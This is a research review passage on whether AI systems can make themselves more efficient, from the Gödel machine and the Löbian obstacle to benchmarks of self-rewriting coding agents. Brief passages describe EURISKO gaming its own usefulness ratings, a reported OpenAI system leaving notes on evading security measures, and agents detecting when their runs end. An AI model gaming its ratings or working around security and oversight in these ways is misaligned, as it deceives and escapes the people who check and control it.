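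2. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more time. Each can also propose a replacement for the machine's current software. The only ways to extend a proof are to add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observation of the machine's own state, so no invalid step can enter.
3. The machine accepts a replacement only after it has proved that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
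4. It then checks that there is still time to switch at the moment named in the proof and hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", even though the machine examines one replacement at a time and so might seem liable to accept a small gain that prevents a larger one. If the machine keeps its current software, it continues searching, so the value of waiting includes any better replacement it might find later. As long as the axioms are consistent, the machine cannot prove that it should switch when waiting is worth more.

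The optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. It means that switching to the new software now is better than continuing to search with the old software, not that the new software is the fastest possible. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, a rewrite proved optimal from them could make the machine worse.

Some of the proofs a Gödel machine needs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either option. Limited efficiency gains like this suit the design best, because the new software does the same things as the old software, but sooner.

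Proving a benefit would be infeasible for most changes to a real AI system. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help. It must also ignore rewrites whose proofs it can't find with its available time and memory. Proving that a language model's answers stay equally good when its weights are stored in fewer bits would also require axioms describing what people will ask and what makes an answer good, and nobody has those axioms.

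Schmidhuber responds to the worry about undecidability by saying that the Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove useful, and that people "cannot do much either" in such cases. He is right about the machine but underrates what engineers do without proofs. They change the program, measure it and undo the change if it's worse. Schmidhuber's group had already built learners that kept or reversed changes to themselves according to the rewards that followed. He considers this approach theoretically weaker than the Gödel machine, but it needs no axioms about the environment. Later agents that rewrite their own code also use testing instead of proof.

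### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty for agents that rely on proof. A "tiling" agent approves building successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, which approve similar successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into the Löbian obstacle.

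Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is good, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it knows that T will have proved each of the successor's actions good. To approve the successor, it must conclude that those actions really will be good. It therefore needs T to prove, for statements about actions in general, "if T proves this statement, the statement is true".

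Löb's theorem prevents this. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved that sentence for every P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't supply the general guarantee. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because T may be able to prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

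This means an agent can't establish blanket trust in a successor through proof alone, but most efficiency gains don't need such trust. If the agent only has to decide whether a change is better than no change, it can prove that the new kernel returns the same numbers as the old one in half the time. The agent will then do what it would have done with the old kernel, but sooner. It doesn't have to prove that its reasoning is sound, because the new kernel doesn't change that reasoning.

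The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, a point that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Language models don't normally require a formal proof before they act, so the obstacle limits them less than it limits certain idealised designs.

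### Other proposed limits

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many more arguments against software that improves itself without limit. Several concern what a system can do, and these fail when applied to the resources it needs to run.

One argument that a program can't extend its own abilities is a proof by contradiction. If a program supposedly can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along. Whether or not this argument works for intelligence, it doesn't apply to efficiency, because a program that takes ten seconds to do a task can, without contradiction, produce a program that does it in five.

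Another result comes from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who showed that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the program receives nothing from outside, the first version and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version. After a million rewrites, n adds only about 20 bits. But a program can become faster without containing more information in this sense. For example, a program that stores a table of results it used to recalculate may run a hundred times faster, even though everything in the table can be derived from the original program.

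Yampolskiy also argues that a system would need all its memory to hold a complete model of itself, leaving no room to record what the model does. But saving resources rarely requires a complete self-model, just as it doesn't require understanding every weight.

Yampolskiy's objection that no change is purely an improvement is more serious. He asks how one would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. The same problem arises when a change saves time but uses more memory, or saves money but produces worse answers to rare questions. His claim is too strong, since reading a file once instead of five times need not make anything worse. But trade-offs are common, so a reliable evaluator matters. Yampolskiy adds that small errors that do no visible harm could accumulate over many rewrites until the program fails.

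Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform. Yampolskiy thinks present systems are probably very far from reaching them, so we can infer little from the limits about savings in the near future.

The theorems rule out a guaranteed optimum but not ordinary improvement. A forecaster can't assume that a capable system will find every saving or be able to prove each change safe. But the theorems don't prevent the system from making its serving software 20% cheaper to run this month and 5% cheaper the next.

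### The value of further thought

Yampolskiy describes a "procrastination paradox", in which a system never makes a worthwhile change because making it later would be just as good. Delaying an efficiency improvement is worse than making it now, because every run in the meantime uses more resources than it needs to. But searching for improvements also uses resources, so it is a mistake if the search uses more than the remaining runs could save.

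The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They treated each computation as an action. Its value is how much the agent expects the computation to improve its eventual action, minus the loss from the time it takes. A computation that could not change what the agent does has no benefit.

Suppose an agent has a plan that will cost $0.10, and it could spend $0.01 looking for a better one. If it has a 20% chance of finding a plan that costs $0.04, the expected saving is 0.2 × $0.06, or $0.012, so searching saves a net $0.002 on average. If the chance is only 10%, the expected saving is $0.006, so searching loses $0.004 on average and the agent should carry out the plan it already has.

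But the agent also has to estimate whether the chance is 10% or 20%, which takes computation. It would have to decide whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that decision is worth the effort, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stopped this regress with approximations that need little computation, such as judging each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards.

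Dividing thinking time perfectly is hard even in simple cases. According to Yampolskiy's survey, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how to divide thinking time among several problems when more time on each gives a better answer. They proved that the task is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. A system that always computed the ideal allocation could spend more time on that than on the problems themselves.

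Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by assessing whole programs instead of individual decisions. Let V(q, M, E) be the expected result of running program q on machine M in environment E. A program q* is bounded optimal if

V(q*, M, E) ≥ V(q, M, E) for every program q that M can run.

If a machine has one second to sort each letter, a program that reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds misses every deadline, so one that reads 95% correctly in half a second is better. The program doesn't need to make this comparison or calculate how long to run. Its designer can compare the programs beforehand, which uses none of the one second.

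Russell and Subramanian show that for some restricted types of agent, a designer can find the bounded-optimal arrangement efficiently. For others they propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. As in Hutter's theorem, allowing a constant-factor loss in speed makes the goal easier to reach.

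Bounded optimality also allows a highly efficient system to be unable to optimise itself. The best letter-sorting program for a small chip probably contains no code for improving itself, because such code would take up time and memory that sorting needs. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding thing his own machine can do is repeat one simple action as quickly as possible, it may similarly delete most of its other software, including the proof searcher.

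### When a search for savings pays

For a system that will do the same kind of task many times, one can estimate whether a search is worthwhile with a simple formula. Let S be the cost of the search, p the chance that it succeeds, g the fraction of the running cost that a success would save, N the number of later runs that benefit, and c the present cost per run. The search pays on average if

p × g × N × c > S.

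If p = 0.5, g = 0.2 and c = $0.10, a successful search saves $0.02 per run. The search succeeds half the time, so the expected saving is $0.01 per run. It is therefore worth spending up to one cent on the search for a single run, $10 for a thousand runs and $10 million for a billion runs.

S should include the resources used to test the change and put it into use. N counts only runs after the change takes effect and before a new model or new software makes it obsolete. If the change might make answers worse without anyone noticing, S should also include the expected loss. On small jobs, this risk alone can outweigh the saving.

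The regress matters when the two sides of the formula are close, because the decision then depends on a careful estimate of p. But a wrong decision in that case costs little on average. When the sides are far apart, a rough estimate is enough. With a billion runs ahead, for example, a $10,000 search would break even at a success rate of one in 2,000, so nobody needs to estimate p carefully before starting.

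Greater capability makes more searches worthwhile. If a better system raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and halves the cost of a $10 search, the number of runs needed to break even falls from 1,000 to about 280. But each successful search leaves less to save. After a 20% saving, a run in the example costs $0.08. If the next search has only a 20% chance of saving 5%, its expected saving is $0.0008 per run, so at $10 it needs 12,500 runs to pay for itself. An optimiser that accounts for the cost of searching will often stop well before it has found every possible saving.

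Buying an improvement may also be cheaper than making one. Yampolskiy reports Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money through useful work and spend it on improved hardware or software, because it could not compete with a company such as Intel at making them. In the formula, such a purchase has a known price and a p close to 1.

The right decision can therefore differ between a running copy of a model and the company that operates it. Suppose an agent has ten steps left in a task, at $0.01 each. With the same p and g, a search for a cheaper procedure is worth at most one cent, so the agent should finish the task without searching. The operator may run a hundred million such tasks a year, each with many steps, and can justify spending millions of dollars to have the same model look for ways to make every copy cheaper to run. The agent usually can't see how many other copies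 are doing similar work, and the customer who pays for its task wouldn't receive most of the savings.

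## Do capable systems notice waste in their own operation, and act on it unasked?

An agent needs some idea of the resources it is using before it can judge whether looking for a more efficient method is worthwhile. Current models are poor at predicting how many tokens and how much time a task will take, and many keep reasoning long after they could have given the right answer. Researchers have learned this by asking models directly or by analysing their output. There is much less evidence about how systems respond to inefficiency when nobody has mentioned efficiency.

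### Predicting their own costs

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use trying to fix each of 500 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models could inspect the code and run commands before giving an estimate, but were not asked for a repair at that stage. The researchers then compared the estimates with the tokens each model used when it attempted the repairs. The best correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. Those predictions account for about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

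All eight models underestimated token use, especially input tokens. One likely reason is that agents resend their history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, ten steps take 55,000 input tokens and twenty steps take 210,000. An agent that expects ten steps and needs twenty will underestimate its input tokens by a factor of nearly four.

No forecast could have been exact, because token use varied between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Forecasting also added to the total. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, a forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while with GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

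Once a task is under way, an outside program can predict a model's token use better than the model can. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts of their own token use with those of a small statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs. At the start of a coding task, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its total token use were wrong by 152,000 tokens on average, and the predictor's by 144,000. During the task, the average error for the remaining tokens was 126,000 for GPT-5.4 and 80,000 for the predictor. GPT-5.4 was also overconfident. The ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the predictor. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.4, which had no records of its earlier runs to learn from, but deployed models usually lack them too.

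It may matter more whether an agent stops when it is unlikely to succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five leading agents predict at each step how much more budget they would need and raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents' predictions were consistently too optimistic, and they kept working on tasks they would probably fail. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35, and five agents are too few to measure this precisely. Bai and colleagues similarly found that most models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2.

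Models tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use, but some overestimate how long they will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times too high, and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Two small open models typically guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, which depends on the chips and software that run them. To test whether GPT-5 was relying on how hard a task sounds, he chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder was quicker. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two pairs.

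Later models' forecasts are still inaccurate on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no limit. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, and most were too high. However, they rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's forecasts were on average about three times too high for both short and long tasks, so an operator could remove most of that bias by dividing them by three.

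The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, as long as they could see the record of the session. Sol's estimates were typically within 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' to about 2.6. The agents were evidently reading the time from their records, with no internal sense of it. They could still optimise themselves without that sense, since human engineers also use measuring tools to find the slow parts of a program. But someone has to give the agent a clock and a token counter, or it has to think to look for them.

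Predicting how many tokens a task will use is also a different skill from noticing waste. An agent might correctly forecast that a task will take two million tokens without realising that half of them are unnecessary, or notice that it is rereading a file without being able to predict the total for the whole task.

Bai and colleagues' records contain much apparent waste of this kind. Expensive runs repeated many more views and edits of the same file than cheap runs of the same task. In several of the costlier models, about half of all file actions were repeats. Some repeats are necessary because a file has changed, but accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The models also differed widely in token use on tasks they all solved. An agent needs no special access to avoid rereading a file, so lack of permission can't explain this waste.

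### Reasoning past the answer

The clearest evidence of waste comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) called this "overthinking" and found that two such models tended to produce more solutions per response when the mathematics problems were easier, with one response containing 13.

More recent work measures how much of the reasoning a model could have left out. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 pieces of reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. They cut each one off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the full reasoning has N steps and the model first answers correctly after k of them, the redundancy is

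ρ = 1 − k/N.

If a model writes 20 steps but can already answer correctly after four, the redundancy is 80%. Average redundancy across four models and two sets of mathematics problems was between 61% and 93%. Even on the hardest problems, it was between 46% and 85%.

These figures probably overstate the waste. The researchers could find the earliest correct answer because they knew the answer and the model did not. The earliest correct answer may also be a lucky guess. If a forced guess after each of 20 steps had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess would be 88%. A check that changes nothing in one problem may also catch an error in the next. When Zhai and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4o mini, answer from the same opening steps, average redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

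*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counted only the tokens a model wrote after settling on its final answer, and these still made up 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in the five models it tested. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found across six models that later steps mostly leave accuracy unchanged, and that harmful changes become relatively more common. The exact share of waste depends on how it is defined, but it seems well established that the share is large in these models. Such tests require access to a model's full reasoning, so the figures may not apply to leading commercial models.

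Zhai and colleagues attribute the waste to the way developers train these models. If training rewards a correct answer and ignores length, another step carries no penalty and might help. They prove that under such a reward no finite expected stopping time is optimal. The proof concerns an idealised process, whereas real models do stop, and extra reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. But the argument still explains why models don't become brief on their own.

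To fix this, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for each step. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per step, 50 more steps reduce the reward by 0.05. The extra steps are then worth taking only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

Training models to reason efficiently does seem to reduce waste. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images. DualMind-VLM, whose developers trained it to choose between fast and slow reasoning, produced about 5 unnecessary statements after first reaching a correct answer, compared with about 18 for R1-VL.

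As with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, this economy comes from the training objective. The model may have learned only a habit of brevity, without weighing whether another step is worth taking. One way to test this would be to state in the model's background information, after training, that each web search now costs ten times as much as before, without asking it to economise. A model that works out savings for itself would search less, while one with only a habit of brevity would search as often as before.

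### Knowledge of internal states

A system could in principle also find waste by introspection, using information about its own internal states instead of a log. According to Garikaparthi's summary of research on introspection, models with suitable training can access limited information about their own tendencies or about some states that researchers insert, but these abilities are "narrow and brittle".

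In one of the experiments he cites, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information about itself that the examples didn't contain. The result held on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

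In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Neither experiment was about efficiency. To find waste in its weights by introspection, a model would have to recognise that some part of its computation contributes nothing to the answer, which is much harder than sometimes naming a single inserted concept.

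### Choosing what to improve

A system that works without direction also has to decide which improvement to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a test of a similar decision in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

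The improvement between the two models is more informative than either figure, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Taking 64% and 20% as a rough guide, a model would match the researchers overall only if they chose badly about 68% of the time. The judge may also have favoured suggestions from a model like itself, though the low score on the second set suggests that it didn't favour them regardless of quality. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

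In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents choose to change when they have a broad goal and can decide how to pursue it. The benchmark contains ten research projects, each with a program that trains or modifies a model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the program's training algorithm. The researchers then run the revised program from the beginning, for up to twelve hours, and score the model it produces. A score of 0.1 matches the original program's result, and 1.0 is the best possible.

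The average score was 0.166, and more than 40% of attempts did worse than the original program. Of the 263 submissions whose changes the researchers could classify, 141 (54%) altered only how the program ran, such as how long it trained or how often it saved its work. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different objective. Submissions that changed the learning method averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that didn't. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the type of change probably explains only part of the difference.

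Most submissions left the core learning method alone, but the share that changed it rose with the amount of reasoning the agents did, from 8% at the lowest setting to about 64% at the two highest. The median cost of the agent's work on a task also rose, from $1.69 to $34.60. Agents may therefore overlook the more valuable changes partly because their reasoning budgets are too small. But even in this benchmark, people had chosen the program and told the agent to improve its training algorithm.

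The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, considers this a general limitation. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in Der Spiegel, reports that Yang said in June that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He also thinks that models are not yet good enough at judging their own results. An example from Anthropic fits the first point. Claude-based agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in an AI safety research problem, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rules.

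Choosing an efficiency improvement may be easier than choosing a research direction, because resource use is often measurable. If a log shows that one operation takes 60% of the running time, the agent has an obvious place to start, but it must first think to produce the log.

### Reasons to save resources, and reasons not to

A system that notices waste and knows how to remove it also needs a reason to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost any goal provides one:

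1. Achieving a goal takes resources, such as time, energy and matter.
2. These resources are limited, so a system that wastes some of them has less to use for its goal.
3. Therefore, a system that pursues its goal rationally has a reason to use resources efficiently, whatever the goal is.

Suppose an agent's goal is to answer as many research questions as it can with $100. At $0.50 each it can answer 200, and at $0.40 it can answer 250, so it has a reason to reduce the cost per question even if nobody has told it that saving money is good. Omohundro thought the same reasoning would lead systems to improve their own software and hardware.

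The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more qualified version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Two such aims are improving the agent's own thinking and developing better technology, which at its simplest means getting more of what the agent values from the same inputs. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as when an improvement would take more effort than it was worth.

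Both arguments work best for an agent with a continuing goal and the ability to keep what it saves. Deployed language models often lack both. A model that answers a customer's question with half the tokens can't use the other half for another goal, and the next request starts afresh.

Many tasks also have a point after which there is nothing more to achieve. If an agent's only goal is to repair a fault and it has a budget of a million tokens, finishing with 900,000 left is no better for that goal than finishing with 100,000 left. Omohundro's second premise matters only if the system might otherwise run out of resources.

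An agent's instructions can also require it to spend more time on a task than it needs. In another part of their study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to keep working on a task for a stated period. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. It ran about 12 times as long on its longest requests as on its shortest, yet its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then paused the program until the time was up. Astra may have noticed that the extra time was useless, but it had been told to use it.

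In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a system with lasting goals might refuse to improve itself, because an improved version could threaten the original just as a highly capable AI could threaten people. If the original can't be sure that the improved version will share its goals, improving itself could defeat those goals. Omohundro had also predicted that AI systems would try to protect their goals from change, so the same agent could have reasons both for and against modifying itself.

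For efficiency improvements, the strength of Salib's argument depends on what the system would change. A faster kernel that returns the same numbers does not change the model's goals. Further training to shorten the model's reasoning could change its behaviour in other situations, and a smaller successor might differ even more. So the argument gives a system reason to be cautious about changing its weights or building a successor, but little reason to avoid improving its serving software. Neither this argument nor Omohundro's argument for self-improvement applies to a system with no lasting goals.

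### Evidence of unprompted self-optimisation

One of the agents in AI4AI-Bench did save resources in a way that fits Omohundro's argument. It had to find the best way to average the weights of 72 models. Testing one combination took about 190 seconds, so it could run only about 75 tests in four hours. The agent loaded the relevant weights of all 72 models into GPU memory as a single matrix and kept the test images there too. Each test then took 0.38 seconds, so it could run almost 38,000 in the same time.

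The agent was told to improve the algorithm, and it worked out for itself that faster tests would help. Its time limit gave it a reason to save time. But the change only sped up its experiments and left the agent's own cost per token the same. Chi and colleagues also say that few submissions involved building a way to measure something before acting on it.

Two accounts, if accurate, show AI systems acting on their own circumstances unasked, but neither describes an attempt to save resources. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. Schlak repeats a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI system had left notes on how future versions could get around security measures.

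None of these studies documents a system that, while doing unrelated work, found a lasting saving in its own scaffold, serving software or weights and made the change unasked. GPT-5.6 Sol did work on serving, but OpenAI had assigned it that task. The lack of examples is weak evidence that systems don't do this, because in most of the experiments researchers told the system what to predict or improve, and so had little chance of seeing it act unasked.

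Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving an agent an ordinary task, such as repairing a website, along with permission to edit its own scaffold. They would plant an obvious inefficiency in the scaffold, such as 8,000 tokens of instructions that appear twice in every request, and say nothing about cost. An agent that mentioned the duplicate in its report would have noticed the waste, and one that removed it would also have acted unasked. If the agent did neither, the researchers could repeat the test and tell it to reduce costs, to find out whether it could make the saving at all.

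## What have agents that rewrite their own code achieved?

Researchers have built several agents assigned to rewrite their own scaffold while the model's weights stay the same. Some solve more than twice as many benchmark tasks as the versions they started from. Few of the experiments measured whether the improved agents cost less to run, and there is little evidence so far that they were better at making further improvements.

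Most of the systems repeat the same loop:

1. An agent reads the current code, usually with records of recent failures, and writes a changed version.
2. The new version attempts a set of tasks.
3. An evaluator scores the results.
4. The system keeps or discards the new version, then starts again from one it has kept.

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, these systems accept a good test result in place of a proof, so a flaw in the evaluator can lead them to keep changes that don't help.

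### EURISKO

Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new heuristics and revise old ones. It stored each heuristic as data in the programming language Lisp, so one heuristic could edit another.

Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, describes EURISKO's best-known success, in the space-combat game Traveller TCS. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles and revised its designs after defeats. It won the game's national championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

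EURISKO also rated its own heuristics by their usefulness. One heuristic made no important discoveries, but whenever another heuristic made one, it added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its rating rose almost to the maximum. This early example of reward hacking was possible because the program could alter the records on which its ratings depended.

Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand (cited in Ren and colleagues' survey of self-improving agents). So EURISKO is evidence that a program can improve some of its own rules without general capability, but not that it can do so without a human evaluator.

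### Coding agents that edit themselves

Language models made it more practical for agents to rewrite their own code, because they can write ordinary code. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tested this with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with a short program, the "improver", which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a model for several improved versions and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs.

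The improvers got better on average from one round to the next with GPT-4, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This is direct evidence that capability matters, since the same loop helped or did harm depending on the model. But the experiment covered few models and a small set of tasks, so we can't tell from it how capable a model has to be.

Xue and Yang found a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment, which *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites. They let a model design its own improvement process as it went along. This worked better than procedures designed by people when the model was strong, but worse when it was medium, so a weaker model may need people to supply the procedure.

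The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) of 2025 edits a whole codebase instead of one short program. The agent that does the coding tasks also edits its own code, so there is no separate improver. Papernotes' *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, a summary of the research, reports that SICA's success rate on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), also from 2025, came from the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It keeps an archive of versions and chooses among them partly by their benchmark scores. The chosen version reads its own source code and a log of its failures, then edits the code. If the new version works, it joins the archive even if it scores lower than other versions.

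Keeping weaker versions helps DGM avoid dead ends. Suppose one version solves 40% of tasks with crude editing tools, and another has much better tools but a new fault, and solves 35%. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would lose the better tools, while DGM can return to the second version later and repair the fault.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an overview by the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 ("Capybara in Silicon Valley"), reports that DGM raised its success rate from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In the process, it developed more precise editing tools, better handling of long histories, and a procedure for generating several solutions and comparing them.

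Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system improves more when it has more computing power. Testing uses much of that power. For example, testing 80 versions on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 full coding sessions.

Two later systems try to get more from each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses which version to modify by looking at how well its descendants do, as well as its own results. Let s and f be the total successes and failures of a version and all its descendants. HGM draws a random number for each version from the distribution

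Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

which has a mean of (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), and modifies the version with the highest draw. The constant κ controls how much the draws vary. Suppose version A and its descendants have 16 successes and 34 failures, and version B and its descendants have 35 and 15. The means are 0.33 and 0.69, so HGM will usually modify B, even if A itself scored slightly higher. Versions with few results have more variable draws, which gives them a chance too.

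Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this method of choosing and changed what the agent studies before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) may also show it attempts at two different tasks, so that it can look for a common fault, or show it how a version from another line of descent handled the same task.

Comparing failures helps an agent narrow down the cause. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, and one is faulty. After a single failure, a random guess at the faulty part has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If a second failed task shares only three of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to 1 in 3. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model, provided that the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes,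 looking for a common one would mislead the agent.

MGM raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it was also useful with a model other than the one that produced it.

### Improvement without benchmark tests

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could leave the benchmark out of the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, works as follows:

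1. The agent reads its own code and proposes several improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same version of the code.
3. Automatic checks discard any new version that won't compile, load or keep the functions an agent needs.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions and decides which changes work together, overlap, conflict, are incomplete or add needless complexity.
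5. It writes one new version that combines the compatible changes. If this passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repairs, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%. Each task accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, so ELITE and DGM differ by less than one task. ELITE took about a ninth of DGM's time and a third of HGM's.

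So a capable model can judge many scaffold changes by reading them. It still needs some tests, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic checks on new versions. The time saving came from people, who designed a faster loop, rather than from an agent working out that it could skip the benchmark.

Judging a change by reading the code may be less reliable when the change is meant to save resources. An agent can see that a prompt repeats instructions, but it is harder to tell from the code alone whether a shorter prompt will lead to more mistakes, and so more steps.

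### AIDE²

The most informative experiment for efficiency comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model or solves a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

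Each research agent has the same dollar budget for a given task, covering both its tokens and the cost of running its programs, so it can't score higher just by spending more. The agent sees only a public score, while the outer loop selects agents by their results on hidden data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so the hidden data changed which rewrites were kept.

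In one eight-day run without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two other runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent, AIDE85, divides its effort among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively. It favours strategies that have done well but sometimes tries the others, and every five steps it continues the best solution under a different strategy.

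Weco compared AIDE85 with its own production agent, which people had developed over two years. None of the four benchmarks had influenced the run.

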